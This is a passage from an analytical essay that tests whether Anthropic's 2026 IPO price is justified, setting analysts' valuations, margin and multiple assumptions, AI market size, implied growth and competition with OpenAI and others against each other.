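New Constructs' *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026) advised investors to avoid the listing. According to Dina's *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (2026), the firm assumed that Anthropic would immediately earn a 10% margin and hold it for a decade, while revenue grew by 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and then 56% a year until 2035. The resulting revenue of $3.6 trillion is about 1.4 times the combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle, which makes the price seem unreasonable.

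But the profit needed to justify a $2 trillion price is almost the same as in Damodaran's example. New Constructs needs three times the revenue because it assumes a third of the margin. (Its figures imply the multiple of 13 in the table at a 10% discount rate.) The required profit is about twice what Nvidia, the most profitable technology company, earned over the past year.

New Constructs also valued Anthropic assuming slower growth. If revenue grows 20% a year from 2028 and the margin climbs to 20%, Anthropic earns $89 billion in 2035 and is worth $144 billion today. The simple formula would give a value of more than $500 billion for that profit, so New Constructs must be subtracting a lot for early losses and investment, or using a much lower terminal value. In its middle case, revenue grows 36% a year and Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion. If the first two years are the same in every case,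 revenue in the middle case reaches about $1.2 trillion in 2035. Damodaran's example had the same revenue but a value of $2 trillion.

Webull's *Anthropic's $2 Trillion Valuation Faces a Reality Check* reports an estimate by Chan Ahn, who runs the private equity firm Tessera. Ahn assumes a lower margin than Damodaran, which on its own would raise the required revenue to about $1.5 trillion. His higher multiple of 25 brings it down to $830 billion. His published figure of $725 billion is consistent with a wait of a little under nine years instead of ten, or with shareholders receiving some cash before 2036. At a discount rate of 13%, his required revenue rises to $950 billion.

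PitchBook's figure looks modest because it is based on a lower price and a nearer target year. Rolfes discounts at 12%, a higher rate than Damodaran's, but compounding at 12% for four years requires only half the final value that ten years would. Reaching $345–450 billion by 2030 would take growth of 62–73% a year from $50 billion, which Rolfes calls unprecedented at this size. At the listing price, the same assumptions would require about $590–690 billion in 2030. Anthropic projects $190–200 billion for 2028.

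Rolfes also valued the company under several combinations of revenue and margin. The most optimistic combination gave a value of $1.15 to $1.65 trillion. The listing price is near the top of that range, and the December price is above it.

None of these authors is neutral. New Constructs sells stock research, and in its report it reminds readers of a similar warning it gave about the office-rental company WeWork in 2019. PitchBook sells data on private companies. Ahn's firm makes private investments, which compete with listed shares for investors' money. Damodaran wrote in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026) that he bought Nvidia shares in 2018 and sold the last of them this year. These interests have no obvious relationship to the authors' answers, and each author states the main assumptions, so a reader can replace any she distrusts.

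A quicker method gives a much smaller number. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, divided $2 trillion by the average multiples of Nasdaq-100 companies, which were 34 times last year's profit and 25 times next year's, so Anthropic would have to earn $59–79 billion now to be priced like the average company in the index. If investors have to wait until 2036 for the profit, it must be about six times as large, partly because they require a return for waiting and partly because a mature company should have a lower multiple.

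### Damodaran's own forecast

On 28 October 2026, two days after Anthropic published its prospectus, Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion by forecasting its revenues and costs, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. He expected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%, and used a discount rate of 9.74%. He also assumed that each dollar invested would add three dollars of yearly revenue. Growing from $53 billion to $1 trillion would then take about $316 billion of investment, which his valuation already takes into account.

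On the fully diluted share count in the final prospectus, Damodaran's estimate of $1.48 trillion comes to about $82 a share, a dollar less than the listing price. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he already knew roughly what price he was judging. As Cape Fear Advisors noted, the press had been reporting a value of $1.5 to $2 trillion for days. Damodaran compared reading the prospectus to studying a gifted kindergartner's report card to decide how much to save for college.

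Damodaran also gave a best case of $1.5 trillion for 2036 revenue and a worst case of $200 billion. If the company's value changed in proportion to revenue, it would be worth about $2.2 trillion in the best case and $300 billion in the worst, so a buyer on 3 December paid for the best case. The real range of values is probably wider, because a company that sells much less than planned usually has worse margins too.

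### How much each assumption matters

The first table shows the revenue that Anthropic would need in ten years to justify $1.5 trillion at a 10% discount rate.

| Terminal multiple | Profit required | Revenue at a 10% margin | at 20% | at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $389 billion | $3.9 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 14 | $278 billion | $2.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
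| 20 | $195 billion | $1.9 trillion | $0.97 trillion | $0.65 trillion |
| 25 | $156 billion | $1.6 trillion | $0.78 trillion | $0.52 trillion |

The second keeps the multiple at 14 and the margin at 30%, and varies the discount rate and the waiting time.

| Discount rate | Matures in 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $0.52 trillion | $0.77 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 10% | $0.58 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
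| 12% | $0.63 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

Phalippou joked that whether analysts value Anthropic at $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether they assume permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. The extra half a point would make that much difference only at a discount rate of about 4.5%, which nobody uses for a company like this. At a 10% rate, it changes the value by about 8%. His broader complaint that the inputs matter more than the mathematics still holds, but the profit margin is a better example, because a company with a 10% margin needs three times as much revenue as one with a 30% margin to earn the same profit.

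### Margins borrowed from software

A software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing, so a large one can keep much of its revenue as profit. Based on the profits and revenues Gerut lists, Apple kept 27% of its revenue last year, Alphabet 33% and Nvidia 56%. The 30% margin in Damodaran's example would put Anthropic between Apple and Alphabet. But Anthropic pays for computing every time somebody uses Claude, and it has to keep training new models.

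A 30% margin after tax is about 38% before tax at the American federal rate. Compute recently took 48% of Anthropic's revenue. If that share held, only 14% would be left for salaries, sales and everything else. PitchBook assumes that compute leaves 40–50% of revenue and that 30–35% becomes free cash, which also leaves very little for staff and taxes. These margins are possible only if compute costs keep falling relative to sales. If Anthropic's margin settles at 15% rather than 30%, the listing price requires $1.85 trillion of revenue in 2036.

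Bears doubt that compute costs will fall faster than prices. Models that anyone can download and run are pushing down the price of using AI by an estimated 30–50% a year, according to Fortune (2026). New Constructs cites an index of the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge. The index fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.97 at the end of August. The firm concludes that Anthropic has no pricing power and probably no viable business.

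That seems too strong. The cost of producing a token has also been falling, and Anthropic's compute bill shrank relative to its revenue while competitors were cutting their prices. The latest evidence favours the bears a little. Rolfes had said the third quarter would test whether the improvement would last, because Anthropic's discount on computing capacity from SpaceX was due to end in July. Anthropic went from a small operating profit to a small operating loss that quarter. One quarter's results aren't enough to separate the effect of the discount from the effect of lower token prices.

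Accounting differences make margins borrowed from other companies even less reliable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as an expense. Suppose the customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and Anthropic makes $24 of profit. Anthropic's margin is 24%, but a company that counted only the $80 it received would report 30% on the same sale. The required profit is the same under either method, so it is safer to compare between companies than the required revenue.

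### Multiples that already assume success

Ahn's multiple of 25 is close to what investors pay for the average Nasdaq-100 company today. As a terminal multiple at a 10% discount rate, it requires profit to grow by about 7% a year forever, even if new investments return 25%. No economy that the company could sell to would grow that fast forever. Otherwise, Anthropic must not yet be mature in 2036 and must have many more years of fast growth ahead. Investors may well believe that, but then the price depends partly on success after 2036, which the calculation doesn't show.

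The problem is worse when the multiple comes from other AI companies or from a market that may be overpriced. At 34 times profit, the Nasdaq-100's recent average, the listing price seems to require only $0.38 trillion of revenue in 2036, less than half what it requires at 14 times profit. Anyone who uses the higher multiple is justifying today's high prices by assuming that prices will be just as high relative to profit in ten years.

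Ahn himself rejects one version of this shortcut, which is to price Anthropic by comparison with Palantir or the cloud company Nebius. Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can stop, while the other two companies have contracts that guarantee future revenue. He also criticizes the $2 trillion price, writing that "you can underwrite the growth or you can underwrite the margin," but buyers at that price have to believe in both.

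### The bulls' reply: growth has beaten the forecasts

Bulls can accept all of this arithmetic and still think the price is reasonable, because Anthropic has repeatedly grown faster than people thought possible. Its run rate grew more than tenfold a year for three years, according to a Reuters report on Euronext's website. In early April, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimated that Anthropic would be worth $560 billion after its first day of trading. A week later, after the run rate had gone from $19 billion to $30 billion in under two months, it raised the estimate to $643 billion and gave a 10% chance of more than $1.04 trillion. The actual figure, on the basic share count, was $1.28 trillion. FutureSearch underestimated what investors would pay, but only the run rate is evidence about the business.

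The bulls' best evidence comes from the revenue path that bears say the price requires. According to New Constructs, Anthropic needs revenue of about $50 billion in 2026, $100 billion in 2027 and $160 billion in 2028 to justify a value of $2 trillion. Anthropic is on course to slightly exceed the 2026 figure, and it projects $195 billion for 2028. If it does reach that, justifying the listing price would require revenue to grow about 21% a year for the following eight years, at a 30% margin. Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management thinks that Anthropic is worth $3 trillion and will have $200–300 billion of revenue in 2028, according to IPO Watch. On Damodaran's August assumptions, a value of $3 trillion requires about $1.85 trillion of revenue in 2036.

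Bulls have also made forecasts that turned out too high. In June, The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) could still describe Anthropic's revenue as more than doubling every quarter, but in the third quarter it grew by 48%. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $0.57 billion. (Some forecasts leave out share awards, which may explain part of the gap.)

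Cape Fear Advisors estimated how much of Anthropic's price depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. It multiplied Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue by what investors pay for each dollar of sales at Alphabet and Meta. At a price of $1.5 trillion, that left 62–69% of the value as payment for future growth. The same method gives 56–65% for Facebook when it listed in 2012, at most 19% for Google in 2004, and more than 90% for SpaceX this year.

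It then ran the calculation forwards to find the return for an investor who buys at a $2 trillion valuation. If Anthropic's revenue is $193 billion next year and then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best comparable decade, the investor earns 11–14% a year. If next year's revenue is only $82 billion, she earns 2–5%, no better than an American government bond. The $193 billion assumes the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the prospectus, and the $82 billion assumes that the third quarter's slowdown continues. The low figure looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October and growth would have to stop almost at once. To reach the high figure, Anthropic would need to bring in the revenue it has projected for 2028 a year early.

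## How large a market, how large a share and how many years the price assumes

With a 30% margin and a terminal multiple of 14, Anthropic needs about $0.9 trillion of revenue in 2036 to justify its listing price and about $1.35 trillion to justify the 3 December price. Each figure equals the size of the AI market that year multiplied by Anthropic's share.

| AI market in 2036 | Share needed at the listing price | Share needed at the 3 December price |
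|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 90% | More than the whole market |
| $2 trillion | 45% | 68% |
| $3 trillion | 30% | 45% |
| $5 trillion | 18% | 27% |
| $10 trillion | 9% | 14% |

A buyer can justify the price with a huge market and a modest share, or with a smaller market that Anthropic dominates.

### What customers spend on AI today

Estimates of AI revenue in 2025 differ by a factor of forty. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists the main ones. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures counted $37 billion, covering only American companies' spending on generative AI. The run rates that AI sellers disclosed add up to $100–135 billion worldwide. The research firms IDC and Gartner gave higher figures. IDC estimated $307 billion for "AI solutions", and Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion for all AI spending. Each figure may be right for what it covers. The most useful comparison for Anthropic's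 required revenue is what customers pay for AI models and products built on them.

AI companies buy from each other, so adding up their sales counts some money more than once. When a customer pays $100 to Cursor, a coding tool, roughly $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI and roughly $30 of that goes to a cloud company, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. The three companies' revenues total roughly $190, although the customer spent only $100. The research firm Exponential View removed this double counting and found $110 billion of generative AI revenue over twelve months, with a run rate of $175 billion in June 2026.

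By late August the run rate was approaching $200 billion, as You and Bye (2026) reported in *An update on AI’s most important number*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic made up $105 billion of sales at that point and have since grown to about $130 billion. Today's total is therefore probably between $200 billion and $250 billion. (S&P Global (2026) starts from a much larger figure, $468 billion for 58 companies with AI-related sales, presumably because it includes suppliers such as chipmakers.)

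Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is a little over a third of that total. That fraction somewhat overstates its share, because Anthropic counts the fees that cloud companies keep as its own revenue. In a $5 trillion market, Anthropic could justify the listing price with half its present share. In a $2 trillion market, its share would have to rise while several well-funded competitors try to reduce it.

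You and Bye describe how growth might slow as the industry matures: revenue doubles in one year, grows by 50% the next, and then grows by 20–30% a year, as it has recently at the large technology companies. If that slowdown starts now from $225 billion, the market will reach $2.9–5.5 trillion in 2036. If growth settles at 15% instead, the market will reach only $2.1 trillion. So $5 trillion is not far-fetched, but it requires growth near 30% a year for eight years after the boom ends.

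### From wages to revenue

The markets that companies claim when they list are far larger. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion, and bankers put the market for xAI alone at $22 trillion. Anthropic's prospectus went beyond the $30 trillion reported in August. It valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, a third of the world economy, and defined that value as their wages, as Cape Fear Advisors found in its method note. Anthropic gave only this gross figure, although a prospectus usually narrows such a figure to the customers the company can serve, and then to those it can realistically win.

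The $0.9 trillion that Anthropic needs is about 2% of the $40 trillion that employers pay people. An AI company can collect only part of what employers save, so the price is harder to justify than the 2% suggests.

*硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (陆, 2026), an article by a journalist for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives an example of how the savings from AI might be divided. A company used to pay $100 for a piece of work, and AI cuts the cost to $60. Of the $40 saved, the company might keep $20, a cloud provider might get $5 and the firm that built the AI product another $5. Competition returns some of the remaining $10 to the customer, so the model's developer gets at most $10.

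If Anthropic collected the full $10, its models would have to do $9 trillion worth of customers' work to justify the listing price, which is more than a fifth of the $40 trillion. At $5, they would have to do nearly half. With wages growing 4% a year, the $9 trillion would be about 15% of the total by 2036.

Some kinds of work are also much easier to hand over to AI than others. 陆 explains that a computer can check whether code runs and passes its tests, so a finance director can work out what Claude saved. It is much harder to put a price on a marketing team's improved creativity. One entrepreneur told 陆 that he had replaced a team of 20 with a core team of two using Claude Code, and partly credited AI agents. This is good evidence that AI companies can earn money now spent on wages as well as on software, but it comes from the kind of work where AI is easiest to check.

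Prices could also fall. Once several models can do a task, customers will pay what the cheapest adequate one charges, however much a person used to earn for it. Alex Brunicki, the venture investor, told Nolan that Anthropic's share could come under pressure as companies adopt specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. But cheap AI can also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so the market could be larger than the wages AI replaces, although nobody has a good way to measure it.

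Uber made a similar claim in 2019, before the AI boom, when it put its market at $6 trillion by valuing all travel in private cars and on public transport. Large claims don't seem to protect a share price. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* reported that SpaceX's claim had not supported its share price.

### Adding the companies together

The revenue one company needs to justify its price can look plausible alone but not when added to what its competitors need. In August, Damodaran added up these requirements for all companies that sell AI products and services. He assumed a combined value of $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low, and an average after-tax margin of 20%. The industry would then need about $5 trillion of yearly revenue if it matured in ten years and more than $8 trillion if it took fifteen. All listed American technology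 companies together had revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to The Next Web.

Sales would have to grow 35–38% a year to go from $200–250 billion to $5 trillion in ten years. The double counting makes this a little easier, because some of the $5 trillion would be AI companies' sales to each other, so final customers would have to spend less than that. But in 陆's example, the AI sellers together collect at most $20 for every $100 of work. Even if final customers spent only $4 trillion, they would have to hand over at least $20 trillion of work, half of today's $40 trillion.

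Anthropic and OpenAI alone were together worth about $3 trillion at their latest prices, on a fully diluted basis. To justify those prices, they need combined revenue of $1.9 trillion in 2036 at a 30% margin, or $2.8 trillion at a 20% margin.

Damodaran and the finance professor Bradford Cornell use the term "big market delusion" for investors pricing each company in a promising market as if it will be one of the winners. In Damodaran's slides *AI’s Winners, Losers and Wannabes*, the delusion starts with founders and their backers, who are drawn to large markets partly by overconfidence. Those behind each company justify its price by the size of the market and play down the competition. Investors then price the companies by comparison with each other, so nobody checks whether the market is large enough to support all the prices combined.

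His clearest case is internet retail in 1999. Online shops had only 0.5% of all retail sales, yet 289 internet companies listed that year, and their shares rose by an average of 90% on the first day. Online shopping did become enormous, as enthusiasts expected, but most of these shares were bad investments.

Damodaran's other cases are cannabis companies in 2018 and online advertising companies in 2015. The advertising case is weaker in hindsight. Investors who held all the online advertising companies from 2015 did well because two of them, Alphabet and Meta, have become two of the most valuable companies in the world.

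That is also the best reply to the delusion argument as a whole. Investors may know that most AI companies will fail and still buy several of them, as people buy several lottery tickets. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutional investors would in effect hold an index of the big AI companies. Brunicki predicted that some companies will become the largest ever built and that many will "go to zero".

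Buying every competitor removes the risk of picking the wrong one, but an investor can still pay too much for the group. In the earlier example, five companies compete for one prize worth $200 billion. An investor who buys all five at $40 billion each pays a fair price. At $100 billion each, she pays $500 billion and is certain to lose $300 billion.

The combined price of AI companies can be too high even if each investor is sensible. People who believe in Anthropic buy Anthropic, and people who believe in OpenAI buy OpenAI. Investors who doubt both mostly stay away, and have no easy way to bet against a private company such as OpenAI. Each company's price then reflects the opinion of its admirers. Investors who buy all the companies, as an index fund would, don't correct this, because they pay whatever prices the admirers have set.

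### How many years the profits have to last

The terminal multiple of 14 contains an assumption about time. At a 10% discount rate, a profit that grows by 3% a year forever is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or about 14.3 times its first year's amount. If it grows at the same rate but stops after n years, the multiple is

14.3 × (1 − (1.03 ÷ 1.10)^n)

For ten years this gives 6.9. The required revenue at the listing price then roughly doubles:

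| How long the profits last after 2036 | Terminal multiple | Revenue required in 2036 | Share of a $5 trillion market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.0 | $3.2 trillion | 65% |
| 10 years | 6.9 | $1.9 trillion | 38% |
| 20 years | 10.5 | $1.2 trillion | 25% |
| 30 years | 12.3 | $1.1 trillion | 21% |
| Forever | 14.3 | $0.9 trillion | 18% |

In a $2 trillion market, profits that lasted only ten years after 2036 would require Anthropic to have 94% of all sales.

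The table is slightly too harsh, because a company that loses its advantage still earns an ordinary return on its capital. For Anthropic this would make little difference. On the assumptions in Damodaran's October valuation, it would need about $300 billion of capital to reach $0.9 trillion of revenue. An ordinary 10% return on that is $30 billion a year, while the price requires a profit of about $278 billion. Roughly nine tenths of the required profit is therefore excess profit, the part that rivals can compete away. (Counting past spending on research as capital, which accountants mostly don't, would lower that proportion.)

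The years in the table are in addition to the ten years before 2036. Even ten further years would mean an advantage that lasts until 2046, twenty years from now. That is the top of the 5-to-20-year range that Mauboussin and Callahan expect most companies' share prices to imply.

Mauboussin and Callahan put the average decline in the advantage on new investment at a fifth a year. If Anthropic's whole excess profit shrank at that rate from 2036, its multiple would be only 3.6 in a market growing by 3% a year. Anthropic would then need $3.6 trillion of revenue to justify its listing price.

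Bulls can point to companies that have done much better than average, such as Alphabet, which still keeps a third of its revenue as profit 22 years after it listed. But Alphabet's search engine has been the same basic product since then, while AI models go out of date quickly. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models released in the six months to 30 September earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic evidently replaces its products faster than its rivals can make them obsolete, but a company that has to win its customers again every six months has more chances to lose them. Its customers' habits and data might last longer than its models do.

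### Implied growth against the record

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. It would have to grow by 30% a year to reach $0.9 trillion ten years later.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion of yearly revenue in about a decade or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median growth was also 30% a year, but they started from about a seventh of Anthropic's present revenue.

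Growth usually slows as companies get larger. Cape Fear Advisors compared the eight American technology companies that have passed $1 trillion in value. Its published returns imply that Alphabet's revenue grew by about 16% a year in its best comparable decade, and that Amazon's, the fastest, grew by about 21%. At Amazon's pace, Anthropic would have about $460 billion of revenue in ten years, half of what the listing price requires.

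For the nearer date of 2031, Bernstein and Cummings calculated that a $2 trillion price requires $519 billion of revenue, although the assumptions they list give closer to $640 billion. Even the lower figure is more than twice Meta's current revenue and requires growth of 50% a year for five years. They point out that it is more than 14 times Google's revenue after its first five years as a listed company, but that comparison is less informative because Google was far smaller when it listed than Anthropic is now.

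Mauboussin's team at Morgan Stanley (2026) used a much larger sample to test OpenAI's forecast. The sample covers nearly 18,900 five-year growth records from 1950 to 2024, for American public companies that started with sales of $2–5 billion. According to *Oracle's Guidance Exceeds Expectations, But Historical Data Paints a Cautious Picture*, OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. In a follow-up, Morgan Stanley called such forecasts highly improbable given history, but added that nothing in past results makes them unachievable.

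The analysts start from the historical record and revise their estimate as results arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company in a thousand ever grows as fast as OpenAI forecast, and that spectacular first two years are 30 times as common among those companies as among the rest. After seeing two such years, an analyst should raise the probability that OpenAI meets its forecast from 0.1% to about 3%, which is still unlikely.

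Historical growth rates would have been a very poor guide to OpenAI's or Anthropic's growth in 2026. Steady growth of 108% a year would have given OpenAI $33 billion of revenue in 2027, but it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its run rate then stayed flat for two months. Anthropic has grown even faster. Its run rate went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, a rise that took the seven companies on Epoch AI's list most of a decade.

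They may still be a decent guide to the 2030s. You and Bye expect the outcome to depend partly on whether revenue grows because the models improve or because more customers adopt them, since adoption slows after a few years. Anthropic's revenue has grown a lot for both reasons. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year when it filed its prospectus, up from 950 in September 2025. Another increase of the same proportion would bring the number to about 150,000, and there may not be that many such customers. Further growth would then have to come from each customer spending more, which probably requires models that can do more kinds of work.

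The slower third quarter might have been the start of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought growth was likely to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The run rate at the end of October was a fifth above the third-quarter pace, which fits that view. Growth at the 2025 rate can't last long in any case. You and Bye calculate that if the leading AI companies tripled their revenue every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years.

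So a sensible test is to assume Anthropic has a couple more exceptional years, then compare the growth it would need after that with the record of other very large companies. The table shows how fast its revenue would have to grow in the eight years after 2028.

| Revenue in 2028 | Growth needed at the listing price | Growth needed at the 3 December price |
|---|---|---|
| $136 billion (twice the third-quarter pace) | 27% a year | 33% a year |
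| $195 billion (Anthropic's projection) | 21% a year | 27% a year |
| $272 billion (four times the third-quarter pace) | 16% a year | 22% a year |

If Anthropic only meets its own projection for 2028, it would then have to grow as fast as Amazon did in its best decade, for eight years, to justify the listing price. If it reaches $272 billion instead, growing at Alphabet's pace would be enough. To justify the December price, it would have to grow slightly faster than Amazon did even after reaching $272 billion.

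## Whether one AI company can win the market and keep the profits

Anthropic can justify its share price only if it wins a large part of the AI market and then keeps high profits for a decade or more. A company can win a large share of a market without keeping high profits. If two developers split a market and customers see their models as interchangeable, each can take the other's customers by charging a little less, so prices fall until neither earns much.

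In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If that is true, today's leader deserves a very high price and the companies behind it are worth little.

### How a lead could become permanent

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers use it. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, and one has sales of $100 billion and the other $20 billion. Training costs the larger company 10 cents per dollar of sales and the smaller one 50 cents. The larger company can lower its prices until its rival loses money, or spend more on its next model and pull further ahead.

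In many industries a growing market makes room for more companies, but the economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this fails when research spending improves a product and buyers follow quality, because the leaders spend more as the market grows. Training costs have followed this pattern. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* discusses an example from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which training costs rise from $100 million to $1 billion to $10 billion in successive years. But Sutton's argument predicts a handful of large companies rather than a single winner.

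Integration could also protect the leading company. A business that has connected a model to its documents, written instructions for it and trained staff to use it has to redo some of that work if it switches to another developer's model. The developer also sees where its model fails on real work, which helps it build a better one.

If integration is what protects a company, Anthropic's position is weaker than its sales suggest. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey of the software that companies use to run AI agents. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform, 52 had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The samples are small, but the gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. Many companies seem to buy access to Claude but build on another company's platform, which makes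 Claude easier to replace.

Money and chips are a further barrier to rivals. Pejic argues that access to capital is a major defence in frontier AI because cash often translates directly into model quality. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion at its listing. OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, although it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, as a person familiar with its finances told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. By Pejic's argument, Google has an even greater advantage, since it designs its own chips, owns its data centres and can pay for both out of its search profits.

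AI that speeds up AI research could matter most in deciding whether one company wins the market. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its newest model doubles the speed of its research. If its rival never gets the same help, the gap grows to 18 months of progress within a year. If the rival builds an equally good model six months later, its research speeds up too, and it stays six months behind. A permanent lead therefore requires each improvement to produce the next one faster than rivals can copy it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes this "closing the loop" the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it, which implies that a rival might close the loop first.

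### What happened in 2025 and 2026

It is too early to know whether anyone will catch the leaders of 2026. But the lead kept changing during the period that Anthropic had expected to be decisive.

In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI recovered in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks this was because people disliked several Claude releases in a row and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. OpenAI told Forlini that its run-rate revenue from businesses doubled that quarter. Then OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to a poor reception, and by the end of November its total run rate was no higher than two months earlier.

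Other companies also caught up. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model comparable to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Google's latest model, Neon, has gained users since its release in late November.

OpenAI's flat run rate is good evidence that one weak release can stop a company's growth, but weaker evidence that customers leave. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed customers for not increasing their spending, which is different from leaving. A company that still sells $50 billion a year with an inferior model has some hold on its customers. The run rate is also an informal measure, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

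The longest record of market share comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns shares in Anthropic. It has, since 2023, surveyed companies that buy AI models.

| Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | Use |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | Use |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | Use |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | Spending |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | Spending |

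The first two rows come from Menlo Ventures' 2024 report, as quoted by Willison (2024). For mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) asked more than 150 technical leaders which models they were running. The last two rows come from *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), a report on business spending on AI. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), that report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Measuring spending instead of use probably raises Anthropic's share, because its models cost more than most. The shares cover only models that businesses buy through an API, which lets their own software call a model, so they exclude consumer use of ChatGPT.

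Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a rival venture firm that owns shares in OpenAI, got a very different result. It surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million of revenue and found that OpenAI had about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each. Each investor's survey therefore ranked a company it had invested in first. Large companies may have favoured OpenAI at the time, but the forecast looks far off now, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.7 times OpenAI's, even with ChatGPT's subscribers included.

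The trend Menlo reports is therefore right, whatever the exact percentages. Bulls can point out that Anthropic's 55% is more than OpenAI had at its peak, and that the three largest developers together took 69% of business spending on AI this year, up from 50% last year. Bears can cite how quickly shares can fall, since OpenAI's 50% share in 2023 halved within two years and Google's fell from 21% to 9% in one. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, has said that no company's lead is permanent.

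So far the prediction of 2023 looks half right. Few companies can afford to compete, but those that can keep catching each other.

### Customers who pay several developers

The lead changes so easily partly because many businesses already have accounts with more than one developer. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, publishes data on what its American business customers spend on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for some kind of AI. The first two percentages add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies in which about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used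 Anthropic, so at least 40% used both.

For such a customer, switching can be as simple as sending the next task to a different model. The research firm Sacra describes companies moving work back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic as each releases a better model. It also reports that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI because Anthropic had launched a competing legal product.

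Academic evidence supports this, with a qualification. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. New models gained users quickly and then levelled off within weeks, and many applications used several models at once. But some new models mostly brought in new users instead of taking them from competitors. The paper concluded that models differ enough for the companies that make them to keep some power over prices. OpenRouter is built for switching between models, so its customers probably switch more than most. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) estimates that they account for only about 2% of worldwide use.

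Anthropic's reported customer retention appears to contradict all this. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that last year's customers, as a group, now spend about nine times what they spent then. Earlier outside estimates were far lower. PitchBook (2026) guessed 140–170% in June, and *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) put OpenAI's at about 115% in March.

The 900% retention figure is a total across customers, so it doesn't necessarily mean, as EconoTimes took it to, that the typical customer spends nine times as much as a year ago. If 100 customers spent $1 each last year, and half have since left while the other half now spend $18 each, retention is 900%. Anthropic has surely lost a much smaller share of its customers than that, but the figure mostly measures how fast spending on AI agents has grown. It can't show what customers would do if a rival's model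 were better for a year.

According to Sacra, Anthropic's customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. That is less than Anthropic sells in one quarter.

### Falling prices

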